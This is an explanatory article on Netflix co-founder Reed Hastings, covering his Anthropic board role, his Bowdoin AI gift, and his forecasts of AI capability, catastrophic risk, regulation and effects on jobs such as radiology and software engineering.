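# Reed Hastings on the benefits and risks of advanced AI

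## Who is Reed Hastings, and why did he join Anthropic's board?

Reed Hastings is an American businessman and philanthropist who co-founded Netflix in 1997 and ran it for 25 years. He has sat on the board of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, since May 2025. In interviews since early 2025, he has often discussed how fast AI is improving, what it will do to companies, jobs and schools, and how badly it could go wrong. He does not do AI research. People listen to him partly because he built a large technology company and partly because he helps oversee a leading AI company. His board seat is also a reason to ask what he stands to gain if his predictions come true.

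### A maths teacher with an AI degree

Hastings studied mathematics at Bowdoin, a small liberal arts college in Maine, and graduated in 1983. Steve Fisk, a professor there, suggested he look at AI when they were talking about careers for mathematicians. "Steve was about forty years too early," Hastings says in Bowdoin News' *Announcing the Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity*, though he also calls Fisk's outlook life-changing.

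Hastings first taught high school maths and one introductory beekeeping course in Swaziland (now Eswatini) as a volunteer in the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas service programme. He then did a master's degree in AI at Stanford, which he finished in 1988, according to Stanford Law School's speaker biography, *Reed Hastings*.

"Forty years too early" is a fair description of the field he entered. In the 1980s, much AI work went into expert systems, programs in which engineers wrote out a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. Today's models get their abilities from training on enormous amounts of data, and very little in them comes from such rules. His degree shows a long-standing interest in AI and probably helps him follow a technical briefing, but it doesn't make him an authority on the systems Anthropic trains.

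Hastings founded Pure Software, which made tools for programmers, in 1991 and Netflix six years later. He stepped down as Netflix's co-chief executive in January 2023, stayed on as chairman, and left the board in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that when an analyst asked about his departure, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said it was unrelated to Netflix's failed bid for Warner Bros. Two months after leaving, Hastings told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Reed Hastings on life after Netflix and the coming 'creative destruction'*, that he had "decided to try something totally different". He now runs a ski resort in Utah and uses large language models to teach himself about luxury property sales and ski lifts.

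He had also served on the boards of Microsoft, Facebook and Bloomberg, so he had experience overseeing large technology companies before Anthropic asked him to join its board. According to the programme notes for Graham Bensinger's *reed hastings*, a long interview from March 2026, he spent eight years on Facebook's board watching the company's reputation fall despite every effort to reverse it, and never saw the decline end.

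### Fifty million dollars for Bowdoin

On 24 March 2025, two months before Hastings joined Anthropic's board, Bowdoin College announced that he had given it $50 million for the Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity. It is the largest gift in the college's 232-year history. The money pays for ten new professors in a range of disciplines, as well as workshops, symposia and student research. It also supports existing staff who want to question AI or use it in their teaching, research or art.

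Hastings, a liberal arts graduate, said he wanted Bowdoin to produce leaders who can be "at home" in both the present and the future technological landscape. He also wanted its students and teachers to examine AI critically, use it thoughtfully and shape its direction ethically. Bowdoin News' *A new gift and initiative* (2025) is the message in which the college's president, Safa Zaki, told staff and students about the money, and it includes a longer statement from Hastings. In it he ties the gift to Bowdoin's old commitment to developing mental powers "for the benefit of society" and says technology is fundamentally changing education and society. Zaki was part of the attraction too. She is a cognitive scientist who builds computational models of the mind, and Hastings named her as the person to lead the work.

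Neither version of the statement addresses catastrophe, although Hastings did bring up human survival when he talked to the New York Times about the same gift. The money goes to philosophers, anthropologists and undergraduates, not to technical research on making AI systems safe. That is a defensible choice if the hard questions about AI turn out to be about what people should value and what they should hand over to machines, but a rather indirect one if the danger is that engineers lose control of what they build.

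A year later the programme was running on a modest scale. Bowdoin News' *From Vision to Impact* (2026) reports that the college had filled three of the ten professorships, in philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience, though the neuroscientist would not start until autumn 2027. Hiring for the other seven was to begin the following autumn. The initiative had supported two postdoctoral and two postbaccalaureate fellows, taken on six students as "ambassadors" who help teach the rest of the campus about AI, and made more than thirty research grants to faculty, worth between $165 and $5,000 each. Thirty grants at the top figure would total $150,000. Such small sums are consistent with the gift being an endowment, since colleges usually invest an endowment and spend a few per cent of it a year. Most of that annual spending will presumably go on the ten professors' salaries.

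Students could get up to $1,000. One recipient used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build an app that helps charities find funders. Another ran an experiment on whether people change their behaviour when they learn about AI's environmental impact, and a third designed an algorithm that combines two established machine learning techniques. There was also a webinar series with faculty elsewhere, a hub for studying AI's energy use, and a hackathon with students from Bates and Colby, two other Maine colleges.

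A team of students, faculty and staff designed an eight-chapter course on the ethics of generative AI, which may be the most widely felt change on campus. Students must take the course before they can use the college's AI tools. Bowdoin says surveys after the course show a significant increase in how much students consider ethical issues, but it gives no figures, and people who have just finished an ethics course are likely to report thinking about ethics. The record so far consists of activity such as posts, grants and visiting speakers, and twelve months is too short to know whether Bowdoin graduates will be more "at home" with AI than graduates of other colleges.

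### The appointment

Anthropic announced on 28 May 2025 that Hastings was joining its board. Lamba's *Netflix co-founder and former CEO Reed Hastings joins Anthropic board* lists the four existing directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; the investor Yasmin Razavi; and Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent.

Hastings was chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not by Anthropic's investors. The Trust appoints some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, that purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.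 The company must balance this purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of everybody its conduct materially affects. Shareholders would probably favour their own interests if they elected the whole board, so the Trust exists to have some directors chosen by people who hold no shares.

In Anthropic's announcement, the Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, cited Hastings's leadership experience, his philanthropy and his "commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges" as reasons for picking him. Daniela Amodei said he understood that technology companies "have a responsibility beyond just building products". The company also mentioned the Bowdoin gift and described the programme's subjects (work, relationships, education, ethics) as close to its own research priorities. It listed his support for charter schools in poor American communities, for farmers in East Africa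 and for cheap smartphones in Rwanda. The case for him was that he had built a very large company and had spent a lot of his own money on public problems. Nobody claimed he had technical expertise, and some people online doubted that his was the right background.

Hastings's own two-sentence statement was general enough that a new director of almost any AI company could have made it. He said Anthropic was very optimistic about what AI could do for humanity and also very aware of the economic, social and safety challenges, and that he was joining because "I believe in their approach to AI development" and to help humanity progress.

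### The reasons he gave later

Hastings was more specific with Bensinger ten months later. The programme's notes say he was drawn by Dario Amodei's unusual willingness to talk openly about AI's frightening scenarios, including the threat to white-collar jobs. This is consistent with the notes' account of a marriage counsellor who, in the 1990s, made Hastings see that he was, in his phrase, a "systematic liar" about putting his family first. The notes describe "surprising candor" as one of the most valuable lessons he took from the counselling. After eight years on Facebook's board, Hastings may have especially liked a chief executive who volunteers bad news, though this is an inference and he is not on record as saying so.

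The best test so far of the company's openness is its S-1, where it had to describe its dangers to people about to buy its shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes at length about AI risk, read the filing closely. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company mentions existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future) only briefly, and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. This doesn't refute Hastings, because lawyers shape such filings and Amodei has said much starker things elsewhere. But Hastings was a director when the company filed the S-1, and it showed less of the candour he admired than the chief executive's interviews did.

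The other reason Hastings gave Bensinger for joining was Anthropic's commitment to democratic values, even at a high financial cost. According to the programme, Anthropic refused to sign a US government AI contract because the terms would have allowed mass surveillance of American citizens, and OpenAI then took the work.

Hastings joined Anthropic's board in May 2025, and the dispute came to a head in early 2026, so the refusal can't have been one of his reasons for joining. At most it confirmed an impression he already had of the company, and people tend to remember their reasons as better founded than they were.

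The dispute also covered autonomous weapons. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company had sought assurances that Claude would not be used for them either, and that the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. Hastings thinks Anthropic is standing up for democratic values, while the government sees a supplier that wants a say in how the military uses what it has bought. He was right, at least, that Anthropic made a sacrifice. It gave up a contract and ended up in court, which is stronger evidence of principle than a public statement alone.

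### What one director can decide

A board of directors hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest transactions and oversees the company's strategy and risks. It acts by vote, so Hastings has one vote in seven and cannot on his own release a model, hold one back or change how Anthropic trains it. He also tends to leave decisions to executives. As chairman of Netflix, he let the two chief executives decide whether to walk away from Warner Bros. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson that being a chairman rather than a chief executive is like being a godparent rather than a parent, and is "a pretty easy gig" as long as things go smoothly.

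In 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. But by October one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-seat board was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell held the Trust's other three seats, and the two Amodeis and Razavi held the rest of the board's seats, so the Trust's directors no longer had a majority in practice. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie, so he would have won if the board had split between the Trust's directors and everyone else.

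When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the Trust kept its four board seats and the founders gained more control over the other three. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this vote elects those three directors, so the founders can fill the seats without anyone else's support. Big suppliers such as Google and Amazon own large stakes with no general vote, and ordinary investors share the remaining 49.9%.

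Hastings answers to the Trust, which can remove him as well as appoint him. The trustees answer mostly to each other, since they fill vacancies in the Trust's five positions by majority vote, and terms last a year with no limit on renewals. The newest trustee, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*. "Controls" may be too strong a word. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, Hastings and the Trust's other directors can slow the founders down, question them and outvote them on an ordinary matter, but they could not hold out for long against founders who had the employees' support.

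### What he may stand to gain

The rule against holding a financial stake applies to the trustees, not to the directors they appoint. American technology companies usually pay outside directors partly in shares, so it is reasonable to assume that Hastings gains if Anthropic's shares rise in value.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion little more than a year later, Fortune (2026) reported. The gain on each share is smaller than that nearly sixteenfold rise, because Anthropic issued new shares in the meantime. The public offering in November priced the stock at $83, and it closed at $88.91 on 20 November. A director who received even a small grant in the spring of 2025 would have done very well.

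This might not sway Hastings much, since he is already a billionaire, still owns a sizable piece of Netflix, and has given away more than $1 billion with his wife for education. But he told Edgecliffe-Johnson that he hopes to make "a bunch of money" from the ski resort: "I like capitalism. I think it's a good marker." Other things besides money could also sway him. A director legally owes the company loyalty, and few people enjoy concluding that a project they have publicly vouched for is a mistake.

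The interest bears most directly on his forecasts. Anyone who says that AI will keep improving very fast and remake every industry is also making the case for buying Anthropic's stock. Fortune attributes part of Anthropic's popularity with business customers to its focus on safety, so a director who warns about the dangers of AI is also describing what the company sells, whether he means to or not. His warnings therefore can't quite be treated as admissions against his own interest, which would make them more credible. His remarks in March 2025, made with the Bowdoin gift, are the least open to this doubt because the Trust had not yet given him a seat.

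## How capable does he expect AI to become, and what dangers does he see?

Hastings expects AI to become better than people at nearly all kinds of thinking, which is the usual meaning of superintelligence. He thinks this could take two years or twenty, and that the difference hardly matters. He worries much more than he did ten years ago about a catastrophe that civilisation couldn't recover from, and about people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example to design a virus or break into computers.

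### From Mars to the near future

At the DLD technology conference in Munich in 2016, Hastings compared worrying about over-powerful machine intelligence to worrying about overweight people on a Mars colony. "We can deal with that later," he said, according to VentureBeat, which contrasted him with more alarmed figures such as Elon Musk.

In the same talk he described a race between carbon-based and silicon-based life and said it was unclear which would be dominant in 100 or 150 years. He thought people might keep up by improving their own genes. His more recent forecasts make that unlikely. If AI becomes twice as good every year, as he now says, it will be about a million times better after the roughly twenty years a genetically enhanced baby needs to grow up.

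Another of his Munich predictions has held up well. He said that in five to fifteen years people would be able to hold a three-way conversation without being sure which participant was the machine. In 2025, nine years after he spoke, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a similar test by text. Each volunteer chatted for five minutes with a person and a chatbot, then picked the human. When the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with instructions to play a character, volunteers picked it as the human 73% of the time.

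By February 2017 he sounded less sure that the problem could wait. Quartz (2017) reported that when he was asked at a telecoms trade show in Barcelona what entertainment might look like in twenty years, he said there was "a lot of debate around what happens to humanity" over the next 20 to 50 years. He wondered whether AI would augment people or take them on, and whether Netflix would end up "entertaining you or entertaining AIs". Business Insider's *Netflix's future could be making entertainment for non-humans* treated the remark mostly as a promising premise for a series. The remark is weak evidence of a settled view because it was partly a way to avoid an unanswerable question about television, though he brought up humanity's future himself.

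In 2025 Hastings told the education podcast Class Disrupted that AI is "on track to be better than us at basically all aspects of thinking" (Horn, *Netflix's Reed Hastings on the Impact of AI on Schools*). He said people debate whether that is two years away or twenty, but the difference is "in the noise" compared with the fact that it will happen. He compared AI to the bulldozer, which mechanised digging as AI may mechanise thinking. He made an exception for feeling, which he regards as much of what makes people human.

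The exception offers less protection than it might seem to, because predicting what will frighten or flatter somebody is a kind of thinking, and a system can do it without feeling anything. The bulldozer comparison is also reassuring because a bulldozer has a driver, while much of the worry about superintelligence concerns systems that choose how to reach a goal without a person controlling them.

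It's also hard to agree that the difference between two years and twenty is noise. If superintelligence is dangerous, the time available to prepare is one of the most important things to know. On the two-year schedule, AI would outthink everybody in about 2027. Twenty years would be long enough to train a generation of safety researchers and negotiate a treaty.

Hastings was more open to the possibility of slow progress in December 2025, when he talked to the Bloomberg presenter David Westin for the Economic Club of New York's *Netflix Founder Reed Hastings on AI and the Future Economy*. He said AI might keep growing exponentially, or it might advance slowly and piecemeal, like the war on cancer, the American research campaign that began in 1971. Cancer turned out to be many diseases, and a treatment that worked on one often did nothing for another. Intelligence could be similar, with each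 ability needing its own breakthrough.

The two paths could also coexist. Knowledge of cancer biology has grown enormously since 1971, but death rates have fallen slowly because trials, hospitals and patients' bodies limit how quickly that knowledge can help. AI's reasoning could likewise improve exponentially while its effects on housing or medicine arrived gradually. That would disappoint anyone expecting quick benefits, but it wouldn't reduce the dangers much, because a system can be very hard to control long before it has transformed the economy.

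Hastings was again impatient with arguments about dates when he spoke to Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, on the podcast Possible in April 2026. According to *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings* (2026), a summary of the episode, he thinks it matters little whether transformative AI arrives in 18 months or six years. He would rather people asked what kind of society they want in 10 or 20 years and which institutions need to change. That is sensible advice for a school board, but less useful to the directors of an AI company, who have to judge whether safeguards will be ready before the next model is.

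### Thirty-two times better at what?

By August 2026 he was leaning towards the exponential path. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson that AI had been getting "roughly twice as good every year" for a decade and would probably continue to do so. At that rate, it would be 32 times "smarter" and more effective in five years. He added that "these things are going to be so much more intelligent than us."

Five doublings do make a 32-fold improvement, but the result depends heavily on the doubling time. If AI took 18 months to become twice as good, it would be about 10 times better after five years. If it took six months, it would be about 1,000 times better.

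The larger difficulty is that "twice as good" has no unit. A model that answers half the questions on a test correctly can double its score only once. IQ doesn't help, because it ranks people against each other, so somebody with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as clever as somebody with an IQ of 70. The figure also can't be used to predict when AI will overtake people. If AI doubles every year and needs two years to overtake them, it must now be a quarter as good as they are. If it needs twenty years, it must be about a millionth as good. Hastings treats both dates as possible, so his rule evidently doesn't measure how far AI is behind people.

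Other people have tried to measure AI's progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, records how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and models have improved faster than that since 2024.

Even at the slower pace, a doubling every seven months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 380-fold in five years. Hastings's rule is cautious on this measure. Starting from a task that takes a person an hour, it leads in five years to one that takes 32 hours, or four working days, while METR's seven-month trend leads to one that takes more than nine working weeks.

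However, METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a 50% success rate isn't good enough for most jobs. Being able to do nine weeks of programming is also different from being 380 times as intelligent. The 32-fold figure is best read as advice to executives to plan for much better AI than they have now. The evidence supports that advice quite well, but it isn't precise enough to support the specific figure of 32.

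### What he meant by survival

Hastings made his starkest remark about AI in March 2025, while explaining his gift to Bowdoin. He told The New York Times that people were "going to be fighting for the survival of humanity" and for its flourishing (*Netflix's Reed Hastings Gives $50 Million to Bowdoin for A.I. Program*, 2025).

Hastings's phrase "fighting for the survival of humanity" sounds like a warning about extinction, but the rest of the interview makes that less certain. He was talking about disruption to things like work and relationships, and he compared AI with social networks, which have not threatened human extinction. They grew so fast that few people saw at first how they would change behaviour. He expects AI to bring a much bigger change and wants people to start early, "before we're overwhelmed by the problems". *'We're Going to Be Fighting for the Survival of Humanity'* (Davis,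 2025) quotes the phrase in its headline but omits the passage about work and relationships, which makes the remark seem more apocalyptic than it did in the Times.

He may have meant both things. He named survival and flourishing separately, and only the mention of survival suggests that humanity might end. But the remark alone doesn't show that he was thinking about machines escaping human control.

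In the same interview he called himself "an extreme techno-optimist". He sees human progress as partly technological and partly moral, and thinks the technology is advancing "very nicely" while our moral and ethical systems need "some bolstering". So in March 2025 his main concern was that people would be unprepared for what they had built. Later that year, he said more bluntly on Class Disrupted that it wasn't clear AI would benefit humans.

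### The Neanderthals

Hastings has also compared people facing superintelligent AI with the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through their territory. As far as anyone knows, nobody set out to exterminate them. They may have gradually lost good hunting grounds to a competitor. The comparison illustrates that a population can be displaced without anybody hating it, whereas people often picture an AI catastrophe as an attack by a machine that hates them.

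The comparison is weaker as a prediction. Archaeologists still disagree about how much competition, a changing climate, and small, inbred groups each contributed to the Neanderthals' decline. The comparison also assumes that modern humans were much more intelligent, which isn't clear. The two populations partly merged, which is why most people outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA. That merging has no obvious equivalent with AI, unless one counts the augmented humans Hastings wondered about in Barcelona.

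The biggest difference is that the Neanderthals didn't make modern humans, and couldn't shape them or choose when they arrived. AI developers can, however imperfectly, test their systems before releasing them, train them to be considerate, or decide to wait another ten years. Hastings sits on the board of a company that has to make such choices, so for him the story should be more a reason to use that power than a reason for fatalism.

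### Nuclear war and bioweapons

He gave his clearest account of the dangers on Possible. The episode summary, which paraphrases him, divides them into two kinds. One is a civilisation-ending event like "Skynet", the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Hastings considers this unlikely but, as with nuclear war, would do almost anything to prevent it because nobody could recover from it. The other is misuse, such as a terrorist designing a bioweapon or a criminal breaking into computer systems. He thinks the industry can deal with misuse by building technical protections into all its products, with regulation to follow eventually.

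The reasoning about nuclear war is sound. People can learn from a mistake they survive, but an irreversible one is worth great effort to prevent, even when it is unlikely. Hastings had long managed people in a similar way. In a talk about Netflix posted by Teach For All (2024), he urged educators to tolerate many small errors while guarding against catastrophic ones. He compared this to raising adventurous children: "A broken arm is okay, a broken back is not."

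Hastings is vague about how unlikely he thinks the catastrophe is. "Low probability" could mean one in ten or one in a million, and a company would behave very differently in the two cases. Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, but that phrase covers more than extinction, so the two men may not be far apart.

Treating AI like nuclear war is also harder than it sounds. Governments own nuclear weapons, can count them, and have spent decades on treaties, inspections and locks that stop a single officer from launching a missile. AI models, by contrast, are commercial products that companies copy and improve every few months. The Skynet scenario is also frightening because an AI could attack without a person giving the order, which a nuclear missile can't do.

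Hastings's remarks to Edgecliffe-Johnson four months later seem to conflict with this. He advised chief executives against spending their time on things that are "very, very unlikely to happen", such as a comet hitting the planet. The advice is consistent with his concern about AI if it is about running an ordinary company. The head of a ski resort can do nothing about a comet and is right to ignore it, but NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid in 2022 to practise changing its course. Like NASA, an Anthropic director can work on preventing a catastrophe, in this case one caused by AI, and so has reason not to ignore it.

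His two kinds of danger also overlap more than he acknowledges. He separates them partly by cause (a machine acting alone or a person with bad intentions) and partly by whether the world could recover. An engineered virus could be both a case of misuse and a disaster the world couldn't recover from. He is also optimistic in calling misuse solvable, because protections only work if every capable developer has them. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and users can then remove the protections.

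The division leaves out the kind of loss that the Neanderthal comparison brings to mind. Even without a Skynet or a terrorist, people could hand over one decision after another to AI because it decides better and faster, until they could no longer take control back. That would be an existential risk, since humanity would have permanently lost control of its future. Hastings came close to this worry in 2016 and 2017 when he talked about which intelligence would end up dominant, so it's odd that his later, more careful list omits it.

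None of this has made him gloomy. In the same conversation with Hoffman he called the next twenty years "super exciting", Fortune reported.

### Can road deaths be a guide?

Hastings has also compared the harms of AI with the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads every year. Americans more or less accept those deaths because cars are so useful, and the comparison implies that AI's benefits may justify some harm. Hoffman made a similar argument at a conference covered by Fortune (2023), saying that if society had considered only crashes and injuries, it would have no cars today and would be worse off.

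This is fair for many of AI's harms. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will hurt some people, and the right response is to weigh that harm against the people it helps and then make it safer. Engineers and lawmakers did this with cars. They studied crashes and brought in seat belts, airbags and better roads, and as a result American road deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than 90% since the 1920s.

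The comparison with driving does not hold for the danger that Hastings himself puts alongside nuclear war. About 40,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States die on the roads each year, or about one in 8,500. A one-in-8,500 chance each year of an AI catastrophe that killed every American would have the same expected toll. To be less deadly than driving, AI would have to carry a lower risk than that, and few of the researchers who estimate the risk put it anywhere near that low.

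Even at equal odds, extinction would be worse than road deaths. After 40,000 road deaths, hundreds of millions of people remain to mourn, sue and redesign dangerous junctions. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, and all later generations would be lost too. Drivers also get something in return for the risk they take, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people who had never used the technology or had any say in it. Road deaths are a reasonable guide to the harms Hastings compares to broken arms, but not to how much risk of a broken back to accept.

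### Had he ever addressed existential risk?

When Anthropic announced Hastings's appointment to its board in May 2025, commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe, asked whether he had ever spoken publicly about that risk. Some noted that the announcement focused on AI's social and economic effects, and said his donations suggested he didn't take existential risk seriously. One guessed that the company wanted a director who would reassure investors.

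Hastings had in fact spoken about AI before his appointment, though not all of it was encouraging. In 2016 he made a joke about Mars and remarked that silicon-based intelligence might come to dominate. In Barcelona he asked what would happen to humanity. Only two months before the appointment, he talked about fighting for humanity's survival in an article about the same gift that one commenter cited as a sign of his indifference.

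The commenters were wrong to suspect that he had never thought about the subject, but they had good reason to be uneasy. In nine years he had made one dismissive remark, one half-joke and one ambiguous statement, none of which showed that he understood how developers might lose control of an AI system or what could be done about it. Eleven months after joining Anthropic's board, he said plainly that a civilisation-ending catastrophe deserves the same care as nuclear war. He may have learned this from the company, or he may have believed it all along and only then had a reason to say it.

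### The rules he wants

Hastings became firmer about regulation during 2026. In April he wanted industry-wide technical protections against misuse, with laws to come later. In a November interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, he said that biosafety protections should be compulsory and that it wasn't enough for AI companies to police themselves.

Biology is a sensible place to begin requiring protections because the harm could be enormous, few legitimate users need help with dangerous pathogens, and a voluntary rule fails as soon as one company ignores it. Compulsory protections would also suit Anthropic, which already spends money on safeguards and would like its competitors to bear the same cost. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but Hastings was asking for a rule that would probably hurt his own company less than others.

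He told Swisher that he expects regulation to come after incidents. Drug regulation followed this pattern. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required drug makers to show that new products were safe before selling them. AI regulation may well come the same way, after a hacking incident or a biological attack small enough to contain.

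Waiting for an incident before regulating is a bad plan for the worst cases, though, just as it would be for nuclear war. Hastings was predicting how politicians will behave, not approving of it. But his prediction makes his call for compulsory biosafety rules more urgent than he made it sound, because if legislators normally act only after a disaster, someone has to persuade them to act before this one.

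Amodei has gone further and called for AI development to slow down. Hastings doesn't appear to have taken a public position on this, although he is a director of the company that would have to slow down. His other remarks offer little support for the idea, because a slowdown is meant to gain time and he has said more than once that the timing is not what matters.

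## What does he expect AI to do to jobs, companies and politics?

Hastings expects AI to take over much of the work of handling words, rules and numbers, and to leave people the work that depends on emotion or skilled hands. He doubts that mass layoffs will follow, because cheaper services tend to attract more customers. He expects established companies to struggle, and he worries about how voters will react if everything changes at once.

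### Lawyers, plumbers and basketball players

His job forecasts follow from his bulldozer comparison, which makes an exception for feeling. According to *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings*, he guessed on Possible that lawyers would be affected most, because so much of their work is verbal and formulaic. He also expects administrative jobs and some software jobs to shrink. He expects entertainment, teaching and leadership to last, because they depend on how people react to other people. "You're not going to watch a basketball game of robots," he said, in a remark quoted in PWS's *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings says STEM is overdone as AI reshapes jobs*.

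He is probably right about basketball. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still watch human grandmasters. But the example may not apply to other emotional work, much of which has no fans who care who is doing it. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Texas radiologist points out that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand. Yet one reader who commented on West's *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (2025) said they would rather deal with Claude than with any doctor they had ever met, because it has no bad days and never runs out of time.

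Hastings said in April 2026 that software is already good at emotional nuance, which makes his own distinction less clear. If he is right, the jobs that last will be those where customers care that a person does the work, and there are fewer of those than jobs involving feeling.

Writing is an awkward case for him. In a New York Times blind test, 54% of readers preferred short pieces written by AI. Hastings wasn't bothered, because he sees a short piece on a topic as different from a story with characters and a conflict. He expects AI to do the average writing and people to keep the best, which would still threaten the work of most writers.

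Hastings thinks the jobs of plumbers, electricians and heating engineers are safe for about 20 years because robots improve much more slowly than software. His evidence is that self-driving cars, after 20 years of development, still cover less than 1% of the miles people travel by road. He also says wages depend on how scarce workers are, not on the value of the work, so he expects pay to hold up in the trades and fall in jobs AI can do. By the same logic, good pay could draw laid-off office workers into plumbing until the shortage of plumbers ended, and plumbers' wages might then fall even without plumbing robots.

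### What happened to the radiologists

Hastings's main evidence against forecasts of mass layoffs is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, radiologists are scarce and well paid. Hastings said on Possible that people are drawn to stories of AI wiping things out, but "it hasn't happened in radiology". He allowed that it might eventually.

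His explanation is that AI makes each scan cheaper to read, so doctors order more of them. A person still has to approve every reading, so the extra scans keep radiologists busy. By his figures, the United States has 35,000 radiologists for 40,000 posts.

Those figures are roughly right. A Yale study counted 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, about 12% more than in 2010, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that there were 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, that average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and that caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

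It's much less clear that AI caused any of this. Quiroz-Gutierrez credits AI tools with making scans cheaper and faster, but Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains on a Pushkin podcast why AI still hasn't made radiologists faster or more productive. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), Anna Gregg, a medical graduate about to specialise in radiology, says she doesn't expect AI to speed up reading scans either.

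The shortage also has older causes, and America would probably be short of radiologists even without AI. The population is ageing and needs more scans. Researchers at the American College of Radiology found that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

Better evidence supports the middle step of Hastings's argument, that quicker scans lead to more scans, but it comes from an earlier technology. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes what happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. The typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient sent home from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Hospitals laid off no radiologists. Doctors found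 new uses for scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

The law also protects radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis made by software alone. West picked ten AI radiology products at random and found that patients could not legally use any of them in place of a radiologist. He argues that radiology is therefore a poor guide to other jobs.

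Lawyers, the first guess on Hastings's list of threatened jobs, have some of the same protection because courts and bar associations decide who may practise law, while clerks and copywriters have almost none.

### Software engineers as the next test

Software engineers don't need a licence either, and AI already writes a lot of code, so what happens to them is a better early sign of what will happen to other white-collar workers. Hastings sees "a substantial chance" that many companies will employ fewer engineers while the demand for software creates openings elsewhere, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Reed Hastings says AI will drive a return to humanities* (2026). Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, went further, predicting in February 2026 that the job title "software engineer" might disappear by the end of the year.

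Three months later, the figures supported Hastings. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that openings for software engineers on the jobs website Indeed had risen by more than 18% in a year, while openings of all kinds had fallen by 4.3%. But Indeed had over a third fewer tech openings in mid-2025 than in early 2020, so growth of 18% would still leave them roughly a quarter below their early 2020 level.

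Beginners have also done worse than everyone else. The share of tech openings on Indeed that accept people with two to four years' experience fell from 46% in mid-2022 to 40% in mid-2025. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Some of this is probably because tech companies hired far too many people during the pandemic, but that doesn't easily explain why the young fared so much worse.

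Hastings will be right only if demand grows at least as fast as productivity. If AI lets each engineer produce twice as much and customers want three times as much software, companies will need 50% more engineers. If customers want only one and a half times as much, companies will need a quarter fewer. In farming, demand grew more slowly than productivity. Machines and fertiliser made food much cheaper, but people can eat only so much, and the share of Americans working on farms fell from around 40% in 1900 to under 2%.

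Hastings's forecasts make this condition very hard to meet. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson that harnessing AI's annual doubling is like doubling a company's workforce every year. Taken literally, that means customers would have to buy 32 times as much after five years just to keep the present staff busy. Radiologists' caseloads took about seven years to grow by a quarter. Productivity will surely rise more slowly than AI's abilities, since engineers also sit in meetings and check each other's work. But the radiology example is reassuring largely because AI has changed radiology slowly, and Hastings doesn't expect the change to stay slow.

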